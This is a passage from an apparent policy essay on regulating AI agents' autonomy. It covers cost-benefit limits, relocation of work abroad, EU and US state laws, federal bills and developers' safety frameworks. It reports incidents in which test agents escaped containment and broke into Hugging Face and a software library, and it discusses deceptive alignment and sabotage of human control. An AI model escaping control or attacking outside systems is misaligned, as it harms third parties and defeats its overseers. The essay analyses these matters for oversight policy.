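Here Δ*p* is the reduction in the yearly probability of catastrophe, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *B* is the yearly benefit forgone, including the cost of reviewers. Suppose *B* is $100 billion and *L* is $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. The limit breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points, because $100 billion divided by $100 trillion is 0.001.

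The result depends heavily on which catastrophe the limit is meant to prevent. Every row of the table assumes that the limit gives up $100 billion in benefits a year. The last row values each of eight billion lives at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use when weighing the cost of safety rules.

| Catastrophe | Loss | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest property loss above California's threshold | About $1 billion | 100 fewer incidents a year |
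| Global disaster | $100 trillion | 0.1 percentage points a year |
| Extinction, counting only people alive now | $80,000 trillion | About 1 in 800,000 a year |

A broad and expensive limit therefore makes little sense as protection against the smallest disasters that meet California's definition. The case for it depends on the far worse outcomes Osogami has in mind.

For those outcomes, the calculation depends most on the unknown probability. With a loss of $100 trillion, if the yearly risk without a limit is 1 percent, the limit only has to prevent a tenth of that risk to break even. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the limit has to prevent all of it, and if the risk is 0.01 percent, no limit at this cost can break even. Several decades without a catastrophe would be little evidence of which figure is right, since a yearly risk of 0.1 percent means one catastrophe in a thousand years on average.

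The amount by which the limit would reduce the risk, Δ*p*, is as uncertain as the risk itself. Reviewers who approve everything would prevent very little, and if companies replaced good automated checks with tired people, Δ*p* could even be negative. Economists could study how companies use agents and perhaps estimate the benefits lost to within a factor of ten, but nobody has a comparable way to estimate Δ*p*.

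If the catastrophe is extinction, the loss is so large that even a tiny reduction in risk would justify a limit. Counting future generations could multiply the loss by thousands or millions, which would make almost any limit seem worthwhile. But the same reasoning would justify nearly any measure that might reduce the risk of extinction, including faster AI research if it might help prevent a deadly pandemic. Choosing among these measures again depends on probabilities, which are far too small for anyone to estimate reliably.

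An analysis that puts a monetary value on lives lost in a catastrophe should also put one on lives lost because benefits were delayed. At $10 million per life, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 lives a year, so a limit could cost that much by delaying medical advances, even if it didn't affect the software industry. Lawmakers can lift a limit if the danger turns out to be small, and many of the benefits would arrive late instead of never. Extinction is permanent, which is a good reason for caution while the probability is unknown, but the deaths of people waiting for a delayed treatment would be permanent too.

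The probability is hard to establish, so lawmakers have more control over the benefits a limit would give up. For example, a limit that exempted proof searches on isolated computers would give up less than one that covered every long run. If a narrower limit cost $1 billion a year, it would break even by reducing the probability of the $100 trillion disaster by 0.001 percentage points, a hundredth of the reduction the broader limit needs.

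## Whether limits would move the work to other countries

Even a limit that sacrifices little is hardly worth adopting if the agents it stops run in another country instead. An agent that escapes control in one country can attack computers in any other, so a country that adopted a limit on its own could lose the benefits of those agents while still facing much of the risk.

Work can move in three ways. Developers can relocate their research, companies can stay where they are but withhold products from a strict market, and users can switch to foreign models or to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. These moves differ greatly in difficulty and expense, so evidence that one happens is a poor guide to the others.

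### When moving pays

A developer gains by relocating if

*C* > *M* + *R*

Here *C* is the compliance cost it saves, *M* is the cost of moving, and *R* is the profit it loses from the market it leaves.

A limit is more likely to drive developers abroad if it applies to agents developed in a country than if it applies to agents sold there. Suppose a limit costs a developer $300 million a year, moving costs the equivalent of $100 million a year, and the country with the limit brings in $2 billion a year in profit. If the limit covers only agents developed in that country, the developer can move, keep selling there and come out $200 million a year ahead. If it covers every agent sold there, the developer can avoid it only by moving and giving up that market, which means losing $2.1 billion a year to save $300 million.

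Withholding a product from a country is simpler than relocating, because nobody has to move. A company benefits from doing this whenever complying would cost more than the product would earn there. Users can switch most easily, since changing models may take an engineer a few days.

### Uber's cars in Arizona

The closest precedent began with a dispute over what counts as autonomous. In December 2016 Uber started a pilot of self-driving cars in San Francisco. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles. It defined autonomous technology as able to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Uber had an employee behind the wheel of each car and refused to apply. Levandowski argued on Uber's behalf, in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, that the cars could not yet drive without someone watching them and were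 therefore no more autonomous than a Tesla on Autopilot, which needed no permit.

Uber argued that California's rules for testing autonomous cars didn't cover its cars because they still needed a person watching, but California applied the rules because Uber was building the cars to drive themselves. Robohub's *Uber must follow California's laws* points out that on Uber's reading the rules would never apply to a test vehicle, because companies test in order to reach the point where nobody has to watch. The developer of an AI agent that still needs supervision could similarly argue that limits on autonomous agents don't apply to it.

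California's permit for self-driving cars cost $150 (The Daily Beast, *California Gives Uber Permit for Self-Driving Cars*, 2017). Lawyers for the state told Uber in a letter that 20 other companies had obtained one (Neri and Tigno, 2016). On December 21, 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, and the next day Uber trucked its cars to Arizona. Arizona required no special permit, and its governor welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads" (Somerville and Sage, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*, 2016).

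Moving was easy because Uber had been testing on Arizona's roads since August, according to emails that CBS News described, and it left behind only a week-old pilot. With *M* and *R* close to zero, even a light duty was enough to make the company leave. But by March 2017 it had decided to comply and return. Reuters' *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017) called this an "about-face". AP's *Uber self-driving cars to return to California streets* (2017) reported that California had approved two cars and 48 backup drivers.

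On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time, and Uber had programmed it to rely on the operator in that situation instead of braking hard. The operator had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her cell phone. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into the car, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations in Volvo's simulations.

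The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to it. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. The NTSB also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a factor, because the state had not asked Uber for a safety plan.

The link between Uber's relocation and the death is weaker than the sequence of events suggests. Uber was in Arizona before the dispute and would probably have stayed there without it. By the time of the crash, it was also testing in San Francisco again. California's permit required trained operators, earlier tests in controlled conditions, and reports of crashes and of how often the system disengaged. A review might have exposed Uber's weaknesses, but the NTSB lists no California requirement for a second operator. California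 required the operator to watch the road, as Uber's own procedures did.

The permit did not drive the industry out of California either. The number of companies with one rose from 20 in December 2016 to 62 in January 2019. Permits are voluntary in Pennsylvania, but all six companies testing there applied for one because it signaled the state's approval. These are light duties, however, and a cap that stopped companies from testing at all would have given them a much stronger reason to leave.

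### Drones that flew abroad first

Permissive rules brought clear benefits in drone delivery. American regulators required a human pilot to keep a drone in sight, which in practice limited unsupervised flight. Rwanda and several other African countries were more permissive (World Economic Forum, 2017).

Amazon blamed regulation when it moved drone tests abroad. It had asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in July 2014 for permission to fly near Seattle, and by December it was threatening to shift more of the work abroad (Reuters' *Upset with regulations, Amazon warns it could move drone tests abroad* (2014)). Canada licensed its tests in three weeks, according to Silicon UK's *Amazon Shuns US To Test Drones In Canada*. Vanian (2016), in *Amazon's Drone Testing Takes Flight In Yet Another Country*, also lists Britain and the Netherlands as test locations. But Amazon was still advertising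 dozens of US jobs on the project, so it moved the flights that needed permission, not the whole programme.

Zipline, an American start-up, began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals by drone in 2016. *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services* cites a study of 12,733 deliveries in which drones cut delivery times by 61 percent and expired blood units by 67 percent. *Last-Mile Delivery in Healthcare* used the staggered rollout to compare hospitals that had the service with those still waiting for it. Deaths in hospital from trauma and from bleeding after childbirth fell substantially, mainly at hospitals near the drone base.

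Regulation was only one of Zipline's reasons for starting in Rwanda. Its chief executive told Digital Trends that the FAA was unusually averse to risk, but also that the service should begin where the need was very high and the airspace relatively empty. After several years of flights in Africa, Zipline got permission to fly beyond the operator's sight in North Carolina (IEEE Spectrum). A permissive country can therefore build up experience that a stricter one later benefits from. This is less reassuring for AI agents, because their mistakes can spread anywhere, unlike the damage from a drone crash.

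### Products withheld from Europe

Technology companies have withheld several AI products from the European Union. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its new models for images and text there, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its licence then barred companies based in the EU from building on those models, although Europeans could still use products that others built with them. Apple delayed some AI features in 2024 because of EU competition law and released most of them there the following spring.

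These cases show that companies will delay launching products in a rich market when they dislike its rules. They do not show that companies will move their research, and Meta kept its AI laboratory in Paris. They are also weak evidence of how companies would respond to safety rules, since the disputes were about personal data and competition. A company in a dispute with a regulator also has an incentive to blame the law for a delay it might have wanted anyway.

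### American companies and Chinese models

Users switch to foreign models more readily than developers move abroad. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. These models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, a delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending figures are a poor measure of how common this is.

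The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes these switches to cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best models. Regulation did not cause them, since no American law limited what the domestic alternatives could do. European companies have made similar choices. The head of the German manufacturer Siemens saw "no disadvantages" in using Chinese open models to train the company's own, according to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

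The investigation is better evidence of how easily users could switch if a limit made American agents slower or more expensive. It also includes DoorDash's estimate that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, a delay that would slow both a move to foreign models and a move back. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairs' warning that removing Chinese models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions.

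A limit on whoever *runs* an agent would still apply to Airbnb if it switched to Qwen, because Airbnb operates in the United States. Such a law would be much harder to enforce against a small firm or an individual whose use of a model leaves no bill, contract or account with the developer.

### Why autonomy leaks more than training compute

A model's training compute is fixed unless someone trains it further, but its autonomy can change at any time, because a short program can turn a downloaded chatbot into an agent. A developer could comply fully with an autonomy limit by releasing a downloadable model that only answers questions, and a week later someone in another country could be running it as an agent with no limit on its autonomy.

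Companies routinely build on released models, including models from other countries. Alibaba counts more than 170,000 models based on Qwen, according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source, Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). The American company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot (Slashdot). Many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama, an American model from Meta, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes. A developer that withdraws a model can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

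A compute limit also leaks, because a model trained abroad above the threshold can be imported as easily as one trained below it. But only a few organisations can afford the largest training runs, which need huge data centres that are difficult to hide. To stop leakage, a regulator enforcing a compute limit has to watch perhaps a few dozen companies, while one enforcing an autonomy limit might have to watch every user of an open model.

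A model works well as an agent for days only if its developer trained it for long tasks, so training determines much of the danger before the model is released. Running hundreds of agents at once also takes a lot of computing power, which most people have to rent. For example, the 1,200 agents that shared a message board in OpenAI's tests could not have run on a laptop. A single capable agent, or a handful of them, would be hardest to stop if run on a few chips that their operator owns.

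Leakage could also increase the remaining risk if people move to less secure systems. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that agents based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. That figure covers one kind of failure and doesn't directly measure catastrophic risk, but it is a reason not to assume that the work is equally safe everywhere.

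How much work can move abroad before a limit stops reducing total risk depends on how risky that work is after it moves. Suppose a limit halves the risk from the work that stays, and a fifth of the work leaves. If the work that leaves is as risky as before, total risk falls by 40 percent instead of 50 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6). If leaving makes it three times as risky, total risk stays the same (0.4 + 0.6 = 1), and if it becomes riskier than that, total risk rises. A limit therefore still reduces risk when a moderate amount of work leaves, though by less, unless the most dangerous work leaves. That is quite possible, because the developers with the most to gain from long unsupervised runs also have the most to gain from moving.

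### Whether rules can follow the work

A large market's rules can spread abroad because companies often find it cheaper to make one product that meets the strictest important standard than to make several versions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. California's permits for self-driving cars worked partly because no serious developer wanted to stay out of such a large market for good.

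The Brussels effect is a poor fit for limits on autonomy. Bradford's argument depends on separate versions of a product being costly to make, but an approval prompt is a setting that a company could turn on for users in Paris and leave off for users in Texas at almost no cost. The effect would be stronger for requirements that a developer has to build into the model during training.

The EU already claims authority over foreign developers. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the EU's AI Office has been able since August 2026 to make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market, and the Commission has asked more than 30 of them for information. But legal experts disagree about whether these powers reach a model that is still in testing, because the law concerns products placed on the market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part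 of an internal test. Enforcement across borders is also imperfect. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software.

Governments can control relocation more firmly through hardware. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced ones. A leading developer that wanted to escape American law would need many billions of dollars' worth of chips and electricity in a country willing to host it, and the United States could block the export of the chips. This makes *M* very large for the developers of the most capable models. The need for hardware is much less of an obstacle for those who only run a finished model, and Chinese developers have already used restricted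 American chips through cloud services in third countries.

The most complete solution would be for the main countries to adopt similar limits. Some governments have begun to write rules for agents. Singapore published a voluntary framework in January 2026 that advises organisations to decide when a person must approve an agent's actions. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, announced in September that she would bring leading AI companies together to discuss how to pace the technology, but neither this nor Singapore's framework is close to a common limit.

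China matters most because American companies are switching to its open models. Its 2025 "AI Plus" plan aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, which suggests the government has little interest in a strict limit. Beijing has also considered restricting overseas access to its leading models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. In October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve agents.

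China's draft export controls would restrict the deployment of listed models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. They exempt technology that is already public and offer simpler licences for open-source exports. They would limit who may receive Chinese technology, but would not limit how long an agent may act without human involvement. They could reduce the supply of future models to people evading an American limit, but would not affect models those people have already downloaded.

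An international agreement on autonomy would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can look for a large data centre by its buildings and electricity use, but an agent that asks for approval and one that doesn't can run on the same machines and draw the same power. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to see the software or its logs, which governments would be least willing to show for military and intelligence work. Sharing incident reports would be an easier first step, because it requires no agreement on a limit, and it would help countries notice when agents that had been stopped in one country reappeared in another.

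## How laws and safety frameworks combine autonomy with other variables

An international agreement on autonomy is a long way off, but the EU, California and New York already include autonomy in their AI laws. All three use it only alongside other variables, and none goes as far as limiting how long a system may act without a person.

### Autonomy in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers only AI systems, which it defines partly as systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Very little autonomy is enough. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system qualifies if a person supplies the input and the system produces an output that nobody specified exactly. Only systems that people operate manually throughout fail this requirement. A chatbot that answers one question and an agent that works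 alone for five days both meet it, so the definition does not distinguish between them.

The Act's duties for the most advanced models depend on a separate test. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Providers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks, including loss of control.

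Autonomy matters in the Commission's decision. The criteria in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) begin with the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also lists the number of users, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can use. In its published answers about AI agents, the Commission says autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". A developer that builds a model for long unsupervised tasks and trains it with 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have the same duties as one whose model is above the threshold. That would partly fill the gap Ord identified, where heavy run-time compute makes a smaller model as capable as a larger one.

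The Act doesn't specify how much autonomy is enough or how to measure it. This gives the Commission discretion to respond to new techniques, but a developer below the compute threshold can't know before training whether the duties will apply. The Act refers to the autonomy of a model, but permitted autonomy depends mostly on the software around the model, so the provision makes most sense if it refers to autonomous capability.

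Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. The code requires them to assess four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It has developers examine whether a model can operate autonomously and plan over long periods. They separately examine what tools the model has and how closely people oversee it. This separates autonomous capability from permitted autonomy and action space, as a careful assessment should. But the code sets no cap, and developers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk.

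Autonomy has a more direct role in the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and law enforcement. These rules require human oversight proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Whether the duty applies depends on the stakes, while how demanding it is depends partly on autonomy. A rough measure of autonomy is workable here, because an error changes the amount of oversight required but not whether the product is legal.

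On November 16, 2026, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers went further, recommending stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse (DG Humana, *When advisers say AI must protect human agency*, 2026). Any one of these properties would be enough, so an implanted defibrillator would qualify through its autonomy alone.

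### Models that are still in testing

The AI Act may not have covered most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. But the Commission told Soares that the duties for models with systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, called the Act "product legislation" and saw no consensus on how the EU's enforcement powers apply to models still in testing.

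These positions are easier to reconcile for a model that the developer later sells, since the duties that come with selling it can cover how the developer handled it earlier. They are harder to reconcile for a model that no customer will ever use, such as the research model behind most of the agents in the July incident. The EU can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but such an order would be pointless if the model was never on the market.

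Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that providers can also respond to enforcement by saying they have shut down one model and moved to another. Pandit suggested that regulators clarify which precautions they could demand, possibly including restrictions on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. Such restrictions would limit action space and would apply to whatever model the company tested next.

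A better regulatory variable would not make a law cover agents that a company never releases. Osogami's cap misses them too, because a company files its limit only before releasing an agent. To cover them, a law must apply to internal use.

### How California and New York define catastrophe

California's SB 53 does apply to internal use. It covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest of them, with yearly revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. Compute and revenue therefore determine who has duties, while autonomy appears in the definition of the catastrophe. Besides causing enough deaths, injuries or damage, the model must do one of three things:

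1. It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the law, a model that assists with weapons can create a catastrophic risk however little autonomy it has, even if it is a chatbot that only replies to users. The law excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from other sources, which works as a simple test of uplift.

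Whether harm from a cyberattack counts depends on the model's autonomy. Suppose criminals use a model to disable a hospital network and 60 patients die. The attack fits the definition if the model worked alone, but not if the criminals directed every step, unless the model also evaded its developer's control. The legislature may have been content to leave attacks directed by people to ordinary criminal law, but the boundary is hard to apply to real operations. In the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code, AI did most of the work but people made a few important decisions. A court would have to decide whether those decisions amounted to meaningful oversight, and whether an attacker's oversight counts at all.

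New York's RAISE Act made a similar division when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention." In the second case, the model also had to do something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. California's law lists particular crimes instead. The version New York's legislature passed had no separate category for evading control. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that bring it closer to California's law.

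In both states, the test depends on whether human intervention is "meaningful." A user who approves 200 requests without reading them has intervened 200 times, but arguably not meaningfully. The test is sensible for judging an incident afterwards, when investigators have the logs, but it would be a poor trigger for duties before release, because a developer can't know how attentively people will supervise its model.

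### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several federal laws in 2026. The most drastic is the superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar announced in September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative definitions of what the bill would prohibit. One is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is a system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Individuals who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison.

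Neither definition depends on how much people let the system do alone. The first would cover Bengio's Scientist AI, which only answers questions, if it became capable enough. The second comes closer to autonomy, since a system must be able to act to carry out a plan, but it would still cover a system that needs a person to approve every step. Cohen and colleagues would ban only capable long-term planners, so their law would give up fewer benefits, but the Sanders-Casar bill would be harder to evade by splitting an agent into a model that answers questions and a short program that acts on the answers.

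The main weakness of the first definition is its standard of comparison. "Human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of an average person or of the best expert in each field. The ban might already cover the leading models of 2026 under the first reading, but might not apply for years under the second. This ambiguity matters much more for a ban than for a reporting duty, because a ban is the most severe kind of cap.

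The second bill, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit its model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking the switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order. The bill leaves the choice of regulatory variable to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would decide which models and incidents the law covers.

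A shutdown order responds to an event rather than a measured property, so regulators don't have to predict which model will cause trouble. But someone has to notice the event first. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff took nine days to connect their agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and until then no government department could have ordered a shutdown based on what OpenAI knew. A power to order shutdowns would also do little about models that users have downloaded and run on their own computers.

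Of the three, the Stop Rogue AI Act is closest to a law about agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards and guidelines for finding, identifying, monitoring and controlling AI agents on an organisation's network. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), the sponsors worry that employees or outside suppliers may introduce agents without the organisation knowing. The standards would help people find out who built an agent but would not test whether it behaves safely, so they are more like a number plate than the driver's licence to which Gottheimer compared them.

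The bill uses autonomy only to decide which systems the standards cover. A mistake about whether something is an agent would therefore do little harm, but the standards would restrain a dangerous agent only if organisations used them. They would also help with discovering undeclared agents, a problem that a cap on actions leaves open. Lawler argues that "a pause is not a safeguard" and presents the bill as an alternative to slowing AI down.

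None of these bills puts a general limit on what an agent may do without permission. The Common Dreams opinion article *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026) calls for enforceable limits on agents' authority, along with incident reporting and independent evaluation before deployment. Such limits would combine permitted autonomy with action space, much as Osogami does, but would not necessarily involve counting actions.

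### Responsibility for an agent's actions in Britain

British regulators have focused on who is responsible for an agent, regardless of how autonomous it is. On October 30, 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications issued a joint statement on personal AI agents. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which introduces the statement, explains that it covers how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents. The official guidance on consumer law, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

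A business therefore cannot escape responsibility by giving an agent more freedom. The rule can be applied without measuring autonomy, and it gives the business a reason to set safe limits on the agent. A law that excused businesses for whatever their agents did unsupervised would instead give them a reason to supervise less.

The comparison with employees has limits. Reed and colleagues argue that agents are less predictable than employees because they do not reason as people do, and that an agent from an outside developer may have a very different risk tolerance from the business that uses it. The user, who knows the task, may also be unaware of the model's weaknesses, while the developer who knows them does not know how customers will use the model. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but also regulate the other companies in the supply chain. *When AI Agents Act,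 Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) likewise finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

Liability is also a weak protection against catastrophe. Under British consumer law, a business can face a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. For a firm with a turnover of £50 million, the maximum fine is £5 million, whether its agent misled a few thousand customers or helped to cause a billion pounds of damage. Once the possible loss exceeds everything a company owns, a larger loss doesn't make the company more careful. Rules that apply before the harm occurs matter more in those cases.

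### What companies track

SB 53 requires large developers to describe their capability thresholds but lets them choose those thresholds. Much of the law's practical effect therefore depends on company frameworks. The three largest American developers have all moved away from treating autonomy as a danger by itself.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories of risk, one of which was "model autonomy". Version 2, from April 2025, split that category up. The ability to speed up AI research became the tracked category of AI self-improvement, alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. Long-range autonomy and the ability to replicate and survive independently became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without the same formal thresholds and safeguards.

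OpenAI used new criteria to separate the capabilities it tracked from its research categories. To be tracked, a capability had to pose a risk of severe harm that was plausible, measurable, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Research categories could lead to severe harm but did not yet meet all the criteria. OpenAI put autonomy in this second group, so it still considered autonomy a possible source of severe harm. It also kept autonomy as part of other thresholds. For example, one way a model can reach the "high" level in cybersecurity is by being able to automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

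The July 2026 incident makes that decision look worse. OpenAI had described long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient to cause a serious harm such as a cyberattack. Its agents then came close to doing that. But tracking autonomy separately might not have helped, because OpenAI was already testing the models' hacking ability when they escaped. The failures were in containment and in responding to warnings.

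Google DeepMind made a similar change. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had an autonomy category for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves. The February 2025 version replaced it with deceptive alignment, the danger that a model deliberately undermines human control. Under the September 2025 version, DeepMind still assesses whether a model has enough situational awareness and stealth to do this. An agent could use these capabilities even when people are checking its work.

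Anthropic combines the variables most explicitly. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, includes a danger called high-stakes sabotage. This concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A model must have all of these properties, so autonomy alone is not enough. The definition fits the causal argument for loss of control better than autonomy alone does, but it requires four separate judgements, and the developer makes them first.

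These changes are evidence of what developers find useful, but they don't prove what predicts catastrophe. Developers also have a commercial interest in selling autonomous agents, and a threshold on autonomy itself would restrict nearly all of their newest products.

### Proposals that score several properties

Researchers have proposed several ways of combining autonomy with other variables. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at the same time. Aguirre's tiers depend on how many of these three properties are strong:

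| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Evidence that major harm is unlikely, and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Much stricter evidence, including an off switch that nobody can remove |
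| Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A leading chatbot is general and intelligent but not very autonomous, so it belongs in the third row. Connecting it to tools and letting it work alone would move it to the fourth. The scheme therefore treats autonomy as adding to the danger of a system that is already capable and general, which fits the evidence on hacking.

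Counting properties gives each of them the same weight. A protein-design tool is strong only in intelligence, and an automatic nuclear launch system only in autonomy, so both are in the second row with the lightest duties. Aguirre's phrase "risk and use" could still lead to strict rules for them, but those rules would depend on the stakes, not on the number of properties. The prohibition in the last row relies on compute, although Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only for light duties. Aguirre uses compute because inspectors can verify a compute cap more easily than a judgement about generality.

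Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep the four scores in their profile separate, so a regulator can attach different duties to different profiles. For example, a regulator might limit access to systems with high efficacy and require monitoring of systems with high autonomy. A profile keeps more information than a single tier, but someone still has to decide which duties each combination of scores requires.

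Two schemes from 2026 take the opposite approach and let the highest score decide. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) would sort systems into three tiers that determine who may obtain them. Anyone could use systems for learning, researchers and businesses would register for more capable ones, and only approved organisations could use the most powerful. An independent body would assess each system's capability, autonomy, domain, and declared use and safety record, then assign it to the highest tier that any of these indicated.

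Toh and Jain's autonomy scale runs from 0, where a system only responds, to 4, where it can acquire resources, create further agents or change how it runs. Extended work with delegated authority is level 3. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards the top tier even if its capability would put it lower, because Toh and Jain think autonomy multiplies the consequences of any misuse or malfunction. But if autonomy multiplies consequences, it adds almost nothing when the possible consequences are close to zero, and a rule that uses the highest score ignores this. They also put any system that its developer offers "for autonomous operation" in the top tier. Taken literally, this would reserve the calculator agent for approved organisations.

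*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) presents a scheme for companies that build their own agents. An assessor scores an agent as low, medium or high on 12 dimensions, including autonomy, the authority to act, access to systems, reversibility and the scale of possible harm. The assessor also assigns the agent one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. An agent is high risk if it scores high on any dimension or has level 5 autonomy. High-risk agents need the most rigorous controls, such as validation by an outside party.

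Rating an agent high risk if it scores high on any one dimension is meant to keep an average from hiding a serious danger. An agent that could launch missiles but scored low on the other 11 dimensions would average only 1.17 out of 3. But with 12 chances to score high, harmless agents may often be rated high risk too. If each dimension had an independent 10 percent chance of a high score, 72 percent of agents would be high risk (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72). Real dimensions overlap, which would lower that figure, but long-term memory alone is enough for a high score, and many ordinary assistants have it.

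Liu and colleagues also calculate an average score to help separate low risk from medium, but under their rules it never changes the result. An agent whose highest score is medium is already rated medium risk, and one with only low scores averages 1, below the cutoff of 1.5. The scheme therefore rates agents by their highest score, with an additional check on autonomy.

Whether a rule requires all of its conditions or only one can matter as much as which variables it uses. Anthropic's sabotage definition requires all of them, so it excludes harmless systems but can miss a dangerous one that lacks a single condition. Schemes that classify a system by its highest score in effect require only one, so they miss fewer dangers but cover far more systems. Rules that require only one condition are therefore better suited to light duties such as registration, and rules that require all of them are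 better suited to caps and bans.

### Five variables and five cases

A simple comparison can show where each variable fails. The five cases are a chatbot that gives competent help with a biological weapon, a protein-design tool that can disguise toxins from DNA screening, a driverless taxi, a system that automatically launches nuclear missiles, and OpenAI's agents of July 2026. The taxi counts as harmless and the others as dangerous. Each variable becomes a simple rule:

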